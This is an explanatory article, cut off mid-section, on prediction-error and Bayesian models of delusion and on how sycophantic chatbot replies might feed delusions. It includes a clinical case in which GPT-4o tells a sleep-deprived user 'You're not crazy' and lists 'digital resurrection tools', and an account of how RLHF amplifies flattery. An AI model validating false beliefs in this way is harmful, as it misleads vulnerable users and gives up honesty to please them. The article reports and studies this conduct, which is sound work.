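# Sycophantic chatbot replies and prediction-error models of delusion

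## Delusions, agreeable chatbots and how a belief is updated

Computational psychiatry describes mental illness with mathematical models of learning and inference. In one family of these models, delusions arise from faulty handling of prediction errors, the differences between what a person expects and what happens. Psychiatrists have recently used these models to think about delusions that some people develop or deepen during long conversations with AI chatbots, which have a marked tendency to agree with their users. The press calls this "AI psychosis". A more careful term is AI-associated delusion, meaning a delusion that appears or grows during sustained use of a chatbot, with no assumption that the chatbot caused it.

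### A clinical case

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, described one of the first such cases in the psychiatric literature and had access to the patient's chat logs. Ms. A was 26 and worked in medicine. She took the antidepressant venlafaxine, and she took the stimulant methylphenidate for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She had a history of depression and anxiety but had never had a psychotic or manic episode. She had worked with large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and knew how they operate, but she had never used a chatbot. After a "36-hour sleep deficit" on call, she started using OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some of her queries were mundane, but others were about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find".

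She spent another sleepless night with the chatbot, giving it details about her brother, pressing it to "unlock" information and encouraging it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible, but it also produced a long list of his "digital footprints" and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As her conviction grew, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, believing that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother.

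Doctors paused the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics in turn. On the third, cariprazine, with clonazepam as needed for sleep, her delusions resolved completely, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the methylphenidate and venlafaxine. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler and instructed it to act as a therapist. By then her account had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep to air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. Cariprazine worked again, and she left hospital after three days.

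Pierre and colleagues argue both for and against ChatGPT having contributed to Ms. A's delusions. Based on the logs, they think it helped to form the belief and did not just supply a theme, as radio and television do in older delusions. Yet the second episode arose largely without its encouragement, which fits a coincidental role better. Ms. A also had a mood disorder, a stimulant prescription and, by her own account, a long-standing leaning towards magical thinking. Her antipsychotic, stimulant, sleep and chatbot use had all changed before the relapse, so their effects cannot be separated in this case. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026), a review of the early literature, concludes that no reported case has established a causal link between AI use and a delusion.

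In psychiatry, a delusion is a fixed belief that does not change in response to conflicting evidence. This definition depends more on how the belief responds to evidence than on how odd it sounds, so a theory of belief updating is relevant to delusions. Psychosis is a broader break with shared reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disorganised thinking. Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) note in *Playing with the dials of belief* that hallucinations and thought disorder have been uncommon in the AI-associated cases so far. Ms. A was in a disorganised state on admission, which made her case closer to full psychosis than most.

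### Why chatbots agree

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user in ways that make its replies less accurate. It can occur even when the user hasn't stated a false belief outright. Ms. A's question about her brother, for example, already leaned towards an answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats a false belief that the user only implies the same as one the user states, and under its definition the belief may also emerge over several turns of a conversation.

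Much of chatbots' tendency to agree with users seems to come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage of training. People compare replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and scores each reply, and developers adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies more often. The people who compare replies have ordinary human biases. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) point out that validation feels good to these raters, so a chatbot may learn to validate beliefs that are neither accurate nor helpful.

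Shapira and colleagues add a proof of when this makes matters worse. They divide the replies the chatbot might have given to a mistaken user before RLHF into those that agree and those that correct. If the agreeing replies score higher on average, even light training on these scores raises the rate of agreement. Heavier training can raise it even when correcting replies score higher on average, because a few agreeing replies with very high scores can outweigh the rest. The size of the shift also depends on how much the original model varied between agreeing and correcting. If it almost never agreed with a given falsehood, training has little agreement to amplify. In their computational experiments, agreeing replies often had higher average scores, and these gaps shifted the models' behaviour in every configuration tested.

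A chatbot's agreement is weak evidence that the user is right, because it partly reflects what people who rated earlier replies liked to read. Its effect on the user's belief depends on how much weight the user gives it.

### Prior, prediction error and precision

Suppose a traveller lifts a packed suitcase and judges that it weighs 20 kg. That judgement is the prior, which is what a person believes, and how firmly, before new evidence arrives. The traveller then weighs the suitcase, and the scale reads 26 kg. The prediction error is the difference between what a person expected and what they observed, here 6 kg.

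How far the estimate should move depends on how reliable the first estimate and the scale are. A certified airport scale deserves more trust than a bathroom scale on a carpet, and a traveller who weighed the same case yesterday has more reason to keep their first estimate than one who only lifted it. This reliability is called precision, and it equals one divided by the variance. A judgement that is typically off by 2 kg has a variance of 4 and a precision of 0.25.

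Write m for the mean of the prior (the best guess) and p for its precision. The evidence has the value y and the precision q. If both uncertainties follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and the error in the evidence is independent of the error in the prior, Bayes' theorem gives:

new mean = m + (q / (p + q)) × (y − m)

new precision = p + q

The term (y − m) is the prediction error, and its sign gives the direction in which the belief should move. The fraction q / (p + q) is the learning rate, the share of the error by which the belief moves. It lies between 0, where the belief stays where it was, and 1, where the belief moves all the way to the evidence. It rises as the evidence becomes more precise relative to the prior.

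Suppose the traveller's guess has a precision of 0.25 and the airport scale is typically off by 1 kg, which gives it a precision of 1. The learning rate is then 1 / 1.25, or 0.8, and the estimate moves from 20 kg to 24.8 kg. If the reading of 26 kg had come from the bathroom scale, which is typically off by 4 kg, the prediction error would still be 6 kg, but the learning rate would be 0.2 and the estimate would rise only to 21.2 kg.

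The second equation does not contain y, so precision grows by q whatever the evidence turns out to be, even when it matches the prior exactly. If the airport scale had read 20 kg, the prediction error would have been zero and the best guess would have stayed at 20 kg, but its precision would have risen from 0.25 to 1.25. If an equally good scale then read 26 kg, the learning rate would be about 0.44 instead of 0.8, and the estimate would move only to about 22.7 kg. The earlier confirmation makes the later correction smaller, which is rational provided that the first scale really was measuring the suitcase.

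That proviso matters because q is the precision a person assigns to the evidence, which may be far from its actual precision. A traveller who does not know that the scale is broken will update as if it worked. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (Sterzer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), a review by psychiatrists and neuroscientists, centres on this point. Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and revises its model when the prediction fails. The revision is a prediction error weighted by precision, as in the first equation. If the brain misjudges precision, its inferences come out false even when the arithmetic is sound. Most theories of how delusions form differ over which precision is misjudged and whether it is set too high or too low.

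The version of Bayes' theorem that uses normal distributions suits quantities such as a suitcase's weight, so applying it to delusions is a simplification. A belief such as "my brother left a digital self behind" is either true or false, and for beliefs of this kind, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on how reliable the evidence is. The normal version is still useful because it separates what a person believes from how firmly they believe it, and the argument about chatbots depends on both.

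### Errors about the world and errors about reward

Neuroscientists also use "prediction error" to mean reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a person expected and the reward they received. People learn from it which actions are worth taking, but it doesn't measure whether a belief is true.

Weighing the suitcase can produce both kinds of error at once. If the airline charges a fee for bags over 23 kg and the scale reads 26 kg, the error about the world is that the suitcase is 6 kg heavier than the traveller expected, and this improves the traveller's knowledge. The error about reward is negative, because the traveller didn't expect to pay a fee. A traveller who learned only from the error about reward might learn to avoid weighing the suitcase.

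Dopamine is the reason popular accounts tend to confuse reward prediction errors with the prediction errors that update beliefs. Sterzer and colleagues describe research that links dopamine to reward prediction errors, to the sense that an event is striking and important, and to the precision of predictions and evidence. Someone who says "the chatbot gives users a dopamine hit, and so they become deluded" moves from the first of these roles to the last without an argument. A reply like "You're not crazy" may be more pleasant than the user expected. If so, the reward prediction error would make the user more likely to keep typing. The additional replies may then change the user's belief, but that is a separate step, which involves the other kind of prediction error. As of late 2026, no known study has measured either kind of error in people while they talk to a chatbot.

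The "reward" in RLHF is something else again. It is a score that shapes the model during training, and the user never receives it.

### The hypothesis and where it came from

When a chatbot agrees with a person's mistaken belief, the person gets little or none of the prediction error that a friend's doubt might have produced. If the person counts the agreement as independent evidence, the belief still gains precision. Over hundreds of exchanges, it could become so precise that a relative, a doctor or a late warning from the chatbot itself hardly changes it. People who already give prediction errors the wrong weight would be at greater risk. These changes in precision follow from the update rule, but it is conjecture that people treat a chatbot's replies this way and that this contributes to actual delusions.

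The idea developed over about three years. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots could generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. As Dolan (2025) summarises it in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, he argued that the danger came from the cognitive dissonance of talking to something that seems alive while knowing it is a machine, and that it grew worse when the machine confirmed far-fetched ideas. His reasoning at that point had little to do with precision. Østergaard had no verified cases and illustrated the risk with invented ones, such as a user convinced that a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot. He later said in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* that the warning had started as a gut feeling, and that he was "quite certain" of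 a causal relationship but his opinion was uninteresting until someone tested it.

Østergaard (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions*, returned to the question after users, relatives and journalists wrote to him about episodes resembling the ones he had invented. According to Dolan, this second editorial made the link to belief updating by comparing a sycophantic chatbot's effect to Bayesian theories of psychosis, in which people give too much weight to confirming evidence and too little to disconfirming evidence. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not fit the update rule directly, because the rule has a single q for each source, whether the source supports the belief or contradicts it. Someone who trusts the chatbot when it supports the belief and discounts it when it contradicts the belief is using two values of q, and a theory has to explain where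 the second comes from. Ms. A may have done something like this with the warning about her brother, though the weight she gave it cannot be determined from her logs.

That same summer Keith Sakata, a research psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, brought the idea to a much wider public. In a thread on X, reported in Futurism's *Losing Touch*, Sakata wrote of having seen a dozen people hospitalised after "losing touch with reality because of AI". Sakata explained that the brain predicts, checks the prediction against reality and then updates, and that psychosis happens when the update step fails. This was a clinician's impression, presented without data, and "fails" could describe different problems. New evidence may get too little weight, so that the belief never changes, or stray evidence may get too much, so that the belief changes sharply after every coincidence.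 A chatbot that always agrees would have a different effect in each case.

Psychiatric researchers have since tried to be more exact. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a provisional mechanism in which a user's vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and factual errors. Morrin and colleagues come closest to stating the update rule. They treat a chatbot's output as testimony, meaning information that reaches the user through an apparently social partner. In their account, the precision the user assigns to that testimony, relative to the precision of the user's existing belief, determines how far each statement shifts the belief. They suggest that warmth, memory of earlier sessions and steady agreement may raise both precisions. In the equations, the learning rate rises with the precision of the testimony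 and falls with the precision of the existing belief, so the net effect depends on which grows faster.

Morrin and colleagues offer all this as hypotheses for trials to test. They also take seriously the possibility that the illness comes first. Someone whose world has already begun to feel unpredictable or frightening, for reasons unrelated to software, may turn to a chatbot for reassurance and use it more and more as the illness advances. Heavy use would then look like a cause of the delusion when it was an early symptom.

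## How miscalibrated prediction errors can start and fix a delusion

Before a delusion forms, many people go through a period that psychiatrists call delusional mood, in which the world feels strange and full of hints. They notice coincidences and sense that something important is about to happen, though they can't tell what. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) gives the example of someone who notices the pattern of door colours on a street and wonders whether there is a reason for it. Later the person may decide that an unknown organisation is using the doors to send a secret message. Prediction-error theories explain fairly well why the doors come to seem important, but they have more trouble explaining why the belief in the message then survives every argument against it.

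### From a stray error to an explanation

Kapur (2003), in *Psychosis as a state of aberrant salience*, gave an influential early version of the idea, based on dopamine. He argued that one of dopamine's central roles is to make events and thoughts salient, so that they grab attention and seem to matter. If the dopamine system becomes overactive, the person experiences unimportant events as striking and meaningful, which is called aberrant salience. The delusion comes later, as the person's way of explaining that experience. In a passage quoted in *Are clinical delusions adaptive?* (Lancellotta and Bortolotti, 2019), Kapur describes a slow sequence in many patients: heightened awareness and anxiety, then a drive to "make sense" of the situation, then relief as the delusion takes shape. Gray (2004), in *On Biology, Phenomenology, and Pharmacology in Schizophrenia*, a letter replying to Kapur,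 pointed to a 1991 proposal that had already made much of the same argument in greater anatomical detail.

Aberrant salience explains why a person starts looking for an explanation. As Diaconescu, Hauke and Borgwardt (2019) point out in *Models of persecutory delusions*, it doesn't explain how the search ends in a belief that nobody can correct.

Paul Fletcher and Chris Frith put the idea into Bayesian terms in their 2009 review *Perceiving is believing*. They treated both perception and belief as inference about what is causing a person's sensations, with no sharp line between them. On this view, a delusion can be a reasonable conclusion from bad signals. If prediction errors carry too much precision, the person can't dismiss them as noise and needs a new belief to account for them.

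*The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (Adams, Stephan and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a car whose temperature warning light is too sensitive. The light flashes at the slightest fluctuation, so the driver takes the car to a garage. The mechanics find no fault, but the light keeps flashing. The driver suspects that the mechanics are incompetent, then doubts the guidebook that recommended them. The driver reasons well from the evidence, and the only mistake is trusting the light too much. But to somebody who has never seen the light, these suspicions would have "an irrational and slightly paranoid flavor".

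In what Sterzer and colleagues call the canonical predictive coding account of psychosis, the brain gives too little precision to prior beliefs, too much to incoming sensory evidence, or both. In the update rule, either fault raises the learning rate, so the person changes their mind too readily. The precision of the updated belief is the sum of the precisions of the prior and the evidence, so a person with weak priors stays fairly unsure after each update, which fits the bewilderment of delusional mood. A person who overrates the evidence soon becomes sure, which fits the conviction that follows that mood.

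Prediction-error models explain how odd experiences can lead to a belief about secret messages by assuming that the brain makes predictions at many levels. Low levels predict concrete things such as edges and sounds, and higher levels predict abstract ones such as other people's intentions. When a low level can't account for an error, it passes the error upwards. A person who keeps receiving errors about doors, glances and overheard remarks could revise dozens of small beliefs, or could adopt one large belief that explains them all, such as "Someone is sending me messages." That belief also changes what the person expects, so a new coincidence counts as confirmation.

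Some of the evidence for weak priors comes from perception. Many visual illusions work because people's expectations override sensory evidence. In the hollow-mask illusion, the inside of a mask looks like a face that bulges outwards. Adams and colleagues cite findings that people with schizophrenia are less susceptible to this illusion. Sterzer and colleagues add that patients' eyes follow a smoothly moving target less well than other people's do, but track unpredictable changes in its motion better. Both results fit a brain that relies less on prediction.

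These findings concern perception, but a delusion is a belief, and the standard experiment on beliefs is the beads task. Participants see beads drawn from an urn that contains, for example, 85% of one colour and 15% of the other, and must decide which colour is in the majority. People with delusions tend to decide after fewer beads, which psychologists call jumping to conclusions. In another version, participants keep drawing and can revise their answer. Adams and colleagues report that people with delusions are more willing to change their minds in this version when the beads contradict them. This is expected if their priors are weak, but strange given that their main symptom is a belief that won't change.

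### What brain imaging has found

Many later papers treat a 2007 study by Philip Corlett and colleagues as key evidence for the theory. People with delusions due to schizophrenia and people without a psychiatric illness learned which foods led to allergic reactions while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers focused on a region of the right prefrontal cortex that had responded to prediction errors in earlier studies. According to Bortolotti and Miyazono, this region was much more active in the healthy group when an outcome contradicted a prediction than when it confirmed one. The difference was smaller in the patients, whose brains responded to expected outcomes somewhat as if those outcomes were surprising.

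Griffiths, Langdon, Le Pelley and Coltheart reviewed this work in 2014 and judged the overall evidence supportive, but they had serious criticisms of the experiments. The patients' behaviour on the task showed no disruption to match the brain signal. The researchers had inferred a mental process from activity in a brain region that may be active for other reasons. The reviewers also thought the comparison trials were poorly chosen.

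Corlett and Fletcher (2015), in *Delusions and prediction error*, replied that the region had tracked prediction errors in several similar tasks, so the inference was reasonable in this setting. They had also run an analysis using each participant's own trial-by-trial predictions, which showed the same group difference and a relation to delusional thinking. They argued that the behavioural effect could be missing because behaviour is a noisier measure than brain imaging, but admitted that this was speculation. They conceded that no single comparison isolates an abnormality of prediction error.

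The experiment behind Corlett and Fletcher (2012), *The neurobiology of schizotypy*, was a cleaner test in healthy people. Participants learned that apples caused an allergy, and then that apples and bananas together caused it. Apples already predicted the allergy, so there should have been no prediction error and nothing to learn about bananas. Some participants nevertheless showed an error-like response in the frontal cortex, and they tended to conclude that bananas caused the allergy too. Corlett and Fletcher went back to the data for their reply to the critics and found that learning about the redundant food correlated with magical beliefs, such as belief in telekinesis (r = 0.5, p = 0.03). This links the brain signal, the mistaken learning and the unusual beliefs in a single task. But the correlation comes from only 17 people, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost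 zero to about 0.8.

None of these experiments varied how reliable the evidence was, so they couldn't test the claim about precision directly. Haarsma, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) varied it in *Precision weighting of cortical unsigned prediction error signals benefits learning*, which studied 20 people with a first episode of psychosis, 24 people at risk of psychosis and 30 healthy volunteers. On each trial, participants predicted the size of a reward and then saw the actual reward. A cue told them beforehand whether the rewards in that block were tightly clustered (a standard deviation of 5) or widely scattered (15). Errors deserved more weight when rewards were tightly clustered.

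The healthy and at-risk groups made better predictions when rewards were tightly clustered. The first-episode patients did not, and they did worse than the healthy group overall. A learning model that weighted prediction errors by their precision best fit the choices of the healthy and at-risk groups, while a simpler model without that weighting best fit the patients' choices. The superior frontal cortex of healthy volunteers responded more strongly to a surprising reward when rewards were tightly clustered. The patients showed less of this adjustment.

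These results are suggestive but fragile. In the patients, most differences in fit between the learning models were not statistically significant. The difference in brain response covered nine voxels, the small cubes into which a scanner divides the brain, and did not appear in a whole-brain analysis. Weaker precision weighting correlated with more severe symptoms across the patients and at-risk people together (r = −0.33), but the correlation was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for group. The patients also had a lower average IQ than the healthy volunteers (106 versus 119), which could have affected their performance on the task. Medication is a less likely explanation, since patients on antipsychotics did not differ significantly from those who took none.

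Even taken at face value, the finding differs a little from the story of the warning light. The patients failed to adjust to how reliable the errors were, rather than simply overreacting to them. This could mean giving too much weight to noise and too little to good evidence. If delusions depend on this kind of fault, better evidence may not help the person much, because they no longer respond to the difference in quality.

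Dopamine's role is also less clear than the theory suggests. Haarsma and colleagues gave 59 other healthy volunteers a placebo, bromocriptine, which boosts dopamine, or sulpiride, which blocks dopamine D2 receptors. Sulpiride reduced precision weighting in the left superior frontal cortex, while bromocriptine did not significantly change it. Antipsychotics also block D2 receptors, so a drug that acts like a treatment for psychosis pushed healthy people towards the pattern seen in the patients. Haarsma and colleagues acknowledge that their results are hard to fit into a dopamine theory of psychosis, because the well-established dopamine abnormality in psychosis is in the striatum, deep in the brain, not the cortex.

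### Weak priors and a belief that will not move

Someone with an established delusion is not easily corrected or reassured. Weak priors don't explain this, because they should make a person easy to talk out of a mistake. Nor does a tendency to overrate all evidence, because the person should then overrate reassurance as well.

The update rule makes beliefs harder to change as evidence accumulates, but not enough to explain why a delusion persists. Suppose a woman places her neighbours on a scale from 0 (friendly) to 1 (hostile). She starts at 0 and gives every odd event ten times the precision of that starting belief. The first event that seems to show hostility moves her belief to 0.91. After ten such events the belief stands at 0.99, and the next event will move it by only 9% of the prediction error. Yet ten equally clear signs of friendliness would bring it back to about 0.5, and the order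 of the twenty events would make no difference to where she ends up. The rule gives no special protection to the belief that formed first, so a theory of delusions has to add something that protects it.

*A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues, 2026) identified 74 models that address why delusions last. Of these, 25 were cognitive-behavioural, 18 Bayesian and 11 neurobiological, while eight centred on motivation, six on associative learning and six on social psychology. Only two were developed mainly to explain persistence. The others were theories of how delusions begin, with an account of persistence added.

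Diaconescu and colleagues propose a Bayesian account in which a delusion first forms and then consolidates. While the delusion is forming, the person's model of the world is uncertain and new evidence changes it easily. Once the person has adopted an extraordinary belief, that belief shapes how they interpret everything else. This matches the course of psychosis, in which delusions are often malleable early on and become fixed later. But the account mostly describes this change and does not explain what causes it.

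Adams and colleagues offer a possible cause. If the senses keep sending errors with too much precision, a weak explanation will not last. The brain may compensate by giving extra precision to the high-level belief that accounts for the errors. In the car story, the driver can live with a light that never stops flashing only by becoming very sure that the mechanics missed something.

Sterzer and colleagues develop this by proposing that low-level priors are too weak and high-level priors become too strong, so a person can resist a visual illusion and still perceive the world in line with a delusion. They cite perceptual experiments in which higher-level beliefs had an unusually strong effect on what people with delusional ideas saw. They also cite a finding that people prone to delusions relied less on priors in perceptual decisions but not in cognitive ones. The proposal is coherent, but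 Lincoln and colleagues ask why the weighting should fail in opposite directions at different levels, and why such a general fault doesn't distort far more of a person's beliefs. They also point to patients who briefly realise that their delusion is false. If high-level beliefs control perception so strongly, that insight should change how things look and allow a lasting correction, but it usually doesn't.

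Another possibility is a primacy bias, in which a person's first interpretation dominates and later evidence has less and less effect. According to Lincoln and colleagues, Ashinoff, Singletary, Baker and Horga argue that over-weighted high-level priors produce this bias. The woman in the example had no such bias, since the order of events made no difference in her case. *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal* gives the idea some support. It reports results in psychosis-prone people that are broadly in line with both jumping to conclusions and a bias against disconfirming evidence, which together would lead a person to settle quickly on a belief and then keep it. These results may not carry over to patients, because being prone to psychosis is not the same as being ill.

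Corlett and Fletcher suggest that memory may help explain how a delusion becomes fixed. When a person or an animal recalls something, the memory can briefly be changed before it settles again, a process called reconsolidation. They describe an experiment with crabs that had learned to expect something frightening in a particular place. When a later experience clearly contradicted this expectation, the crabs learned that the place was safe. When it only reminded them of the danger, the fear memory grew stronger. In someone with psychosis, stray prediction errors might strengthen a delusion in the same way, by repeatedly bringing it to mind without testing it.

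Some support for this account comes from studies of ketamine, an anaesthetic that can temporarily produce psychosis-like experiences. *Ketamine Effects on Memory Reconsolidation Favor a Learning Model of Delusions* is one such study, and Sterzer and colleagues interpret the experiments as linking prediction errors to the strengthening of memories. Lincoln and colleagues are less convinced. Researchers still can't reliably predict whether a reminder will strengthen or weaken a memory, and some findings suggest that reconsolidation can help extinguish a fear. If the account is right, though, talking about a delusion could strengthen it, even when the other party says nothing in its favour.

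Corlett and Fletcher also suggest an explanation that needs no special theory of memory. A delusion forms to explain prediction errors that are really noise, so it never predicts them well. After failing many times to reduce these errors, the brain may start to treat them as uninformative and stop learning from them. In the update rule, the precision of the evidence starts too high and ends too low. The person would then no longer update on a relative's careful objection.

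Several researchers who helped build the theory now think such additions are not enough. In *A new predictive coding model for a more comprehensive account of delusions*, Harding, Wolpe, Fletcher and colleagues (2024) point out that some delusions arrive all at once, as a revelation that seems to explain everything, which a process of gradual correction should not produce. They propose adding a second process, amortised inference, which works like a mental habit, going straight from a familiar kind of input to a conclusion that worked before. Someone who sees a bread knife in a horror film just knows that it will be used for something terrible. In a friend's kitchen, slower reasoning would normally stop the same person from drawing that conclusion. If the person's priors have become very uncertain, the habitual conclusion may go unchallenged.

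Harding and colleagues also describe how such a conclusion could become entrenched. Suppose a speaker makes a mistake and sees a colleague smile, which could be friendly or gloating. If the speaker decides it was gloating, that reading fits the immediate evidence well enough and becomes the starting point for interpreting the colleague's next smile. Over days or weeks, the speaker gets stuck with an explanation that is adequate at each step but wrong overall. Social evidence is particularly likely to have this effect because it is often ambiguous. The proposal addresses both the suddenness and the fixity of delusions, which the older accounts do not, but for now it is purely conceptual, and nobody had built a formal model of delusions on it when Harding and colleagues published.

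### Relief, avoidance and missing contradiction

Most of the models Lincoln and colleagues reviewed give some role to how a belief benefits the person who holds it. Delusional mood is frightening and confusing, so any explanation brings relief. That relief rewards the person for holding the belief, whether or not it is true. Reward prediction errors drive this kind of learning, which can work alongside any of the Bayesian mechanisms.

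A delusion may stay rewarding after the initial relief. Lancellotta and Bortolotti describe a study by Roberts in which people with elaborate delusions scored higher on tests of purpose in life than patients in remission, rehabilitation nurses and Anglican ordinands. This suggests that a person who gives up a delusion might lose a sense of purpose, though it doesn't show that this sense of purpose kept the delusions going. A belief can also become part of someone's identity, and the longer they have acted on it, the more embarrassing it may be to abandon.

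Fineberg and Corlett go further and argue that delusions help people survive. They think a constant stream of unexplained errors threatens to disable learning, and a delusion reduces those errors so that the person can carry on with life. But the belief then becomes as inflexible as a habit. Lancellotta and Bortolotti doubt that delusions generally help in this way. Many delusions take up a person's attention instead of freeing it, and someone who fears persecution may think about little else. The odd experiences that come before a delusion can also last for years, which makes it harder to explain the delusion as a response to an emergency.

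The relief account has a similar weakness. Delusions often cause great distress and lead people to lose their jobs and relationships, and Lincoln and colleagues concede that this harm seems large compared with the benefit of a brief sense of control. One answer is that the relief is immediate, while the person can hardly foresee the harm when the delusion begins.

Avoidance can also maintain a delusion. Someone who believes that the neighbours are dangerous stays away from them and so never finds out that they are harmless. Clinical trials in which patients gave up such precautions provide indirect support. In healthy samples, avoidance and other defensive behaviour were also among the strongest predictors of how severe people's paranoid ideas were, but these studies measured people only once, so they can't show which came first. Avoidance is a poor explanation for grandiose delusions, which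 may involve no fear, or for delusions in people who still socialise and regularly hear objections.

Some models from social psychology also include withdrawal as a factor, because a withdrawn person gets little corrective feedback from others. A person can now withdraw from everyone who might disagree and still talk to a chatbot all day.

Other researchers propose that people with delusions have a bias against disconfirming evidence, meaning they tend to discard facts that count against a belief they already hold. This explanation comes close to restating the problem, and Lincoln and colleagues find that even the correlation between the bias and delusions is not compelling. They also note that healthy people cling to beliefs too, so a delusion may persist without any marked deficit. In their judgement, no existing model gives a satisfactory step-by-step account of what happens when someone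 with a delusion encounters contradictory evidence. This limits what anyone can infer about a chatbot that withholds such evidence, because the theory can't yet be used to predict how much difference the evidence would have made.

### One fault or two

The main rival to the prediction-error account is two-factor theory, which its supporters developed mostly to explain delusions about a single subject. Their usual example is the Capgras delusion, the belief that an impostor has replaced a loved one. Most people's bodies respond more strongly to a familiar face than to a stranger's. In people with Capgras this difference is missing, so a husband may recognise his wife's face without feeling that it is familiar. That experience is the first factor, and it explains what the delusion is about.

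Two-factor theorists argue that the experience can't be enough to cause the delusion. Some people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, also lack the stronger response to familiar faces but do not believe in impostors. Something else must be wrong in people who do, but theorists disagree about what it is. Some think that biased reasoning leads the person to adopt the belief. Max Coltheart and colleagues argue that adopting it can be perfectly rational given the experience, and that the fault lies in failing to reject it later. They connect this failure with damage to the right frontal lobe.

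The same reasoning applies to chatbots. Most people who talk to an agreeable chatbot do not become deluded, so agreement alone can't be enough to cause a delusion.

Corlett and Fletcher reply that the argument for two factors assumes a clear boundary between perceiving and believing. If perception is itself a kind of inference, then one fault in weighing prediction errors can disturb both what a person experiences and how they evaluate it. Sterzer and colleagues add that the same fault may affect different levels to different degrees, which could explain why patients vary so much. But Bortolotti and Miyazono think it is far from obvious that a single-fault theory can explain why the people with frontal damage don't develop delusions. *A cognitive account of belief* similarly objects that the prediction-error account is presented as needing only one factor, yet uses different mechanisms to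 explain how a delusion forms and how it lasts.

The two-factor and prediction-error theories may be compatible. Bortolotti and Miyazono suggest that the first factor in Capgras could be a prediction error, the gap between the familiarity a person expects to feel and what they do feel. Alternatively, the second factor could be a tendency to give new observations too much precision. The prediction-error account would then describe one or both factors in more detail without replacing the two-factor structure. This reading seems the most plausible, since the people with frontal damage show that an odd experience alone is not enough to cause a delusion, and nothing in their case rules out a fault in precision as the second factor.

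### Whether the theory predicts anything

A theory that explains delusions by both weak and strong priors may be able to explain any result. Harding and colleagues warn of a framework in their own field that "seems able to accommodate all possibilities". Shaw, Sumner and Berndt (2026) apply the theory loosely in *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry*. They attribute schizophrenia to priors that are too strong, the reverse of the canonical account, but cite in support simulations in which reducing the precision of priors produced hallucination-like effects.

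Sterzer and colleagues answer that predictive coding is a general theory of how the brain works and was never meant to identify one cause of psychosis. It supplies the parts of a model, and researchers have to find out by experiment which part has gone wrong in which patients. There is some evidence that they can. In one study they describe, researchers trained people to expect a sound together with another signal, until some of them heard the sound when it was absent. People who hear voices were more susceptible, and modelling showed that they had stronger perceptual priors. Psychotic patients who did not hallucinate lacked these strong priors and may even have had weak ones. In another study, healthy volunteers looked at ambiguous pictures. Those prone to hallucinations relied more on prior knowledge of both the overall scene and its details, while those prone to delusions relied less on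 prior knowledge of the details.

So strong and weak priors can go with different symptoms on the same task, which is more specific than saying that priors are abnormal. This also matters for AI-associated delusions, because hallucinations have been uncommon in them so far and findings from people who hear voices may not apply. The reply is weaker on persistence. If a theorist decides only after seeing the data whether a prior was "low-level" or "high-level", the distinction explains nothing. Lincoln and colleagues ask for models that specify in advance which levels change, how precision changes there and under what conditions.

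A rival model called circular inference does not require a choice between weak and strong priors. In this model, signals passing up and down the brain's hierarchy reverberate, so the brain counts the same information more than once. A belief can then be counted as evidence for itself, making the person far too confident without any new information. Jardri, Duverne and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia*, tested the idea with a version of the beads task about fishing. Participants saw two baskets whose sizes showed which of two lakes a fisherman preferred (the prior), and then the proportion of red and black fish in each lake (the evidence). They then judged how likely a red fish was to have come from one lake or the other. Because the task presents the prior and the evidence separately, researchers can estimate how much weight a person gives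 each. A user who mistook a chatbot's agreement for independent evidence would be double counting in a similar way.

Better measurements of precision would help researchers choose between these models, but wouldn't settle what causes delusions. Lincoln and colleagues argue that to show a deficit keeps delusions going, researchers would have to reduce the deficit and find that the delusions weaken markedly as a result. They know of no study that has done this for any proposed deficit or bias.

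## What a sycophantic reply changes in the belief update

In the theories in the previous section, the fault lies in how a person's brain weighs evidence. A chatbot could also mislead someone whose brain weighs evidence well, because the update rule gives sound results only when the evidence is sound. Suppose a man describes a mistaken idea in physics, and the chatbot replies, "You're right. This is a breakthrough, and very few people could have seen it." The reply leaves out the objection that a sceptical friend would have raised. It repeats his belief and claims more for the idea than he did. It also praises him, which may encourage him to continue the conversation.

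Each of these four effects changes a different part of the update. The calculations below apply the rule to invented numbers, so the results show what the model implies and are not measurements.

### Missing doubt and unearned certainty

We can score the man's opinion of his idea on a scale where positive numbers mean that the idea is important and negative numbers mean that it is wrong. He starts at 2, with a precision of 1. The correct score is −4, and a friend who knows some physics tells him so. If he gives the friend's opinion a precision of 1 as well, the prediction error is −6, the learning rate is 1/2, and his belief falls to −1, so he now suspects that the idea is wrong.

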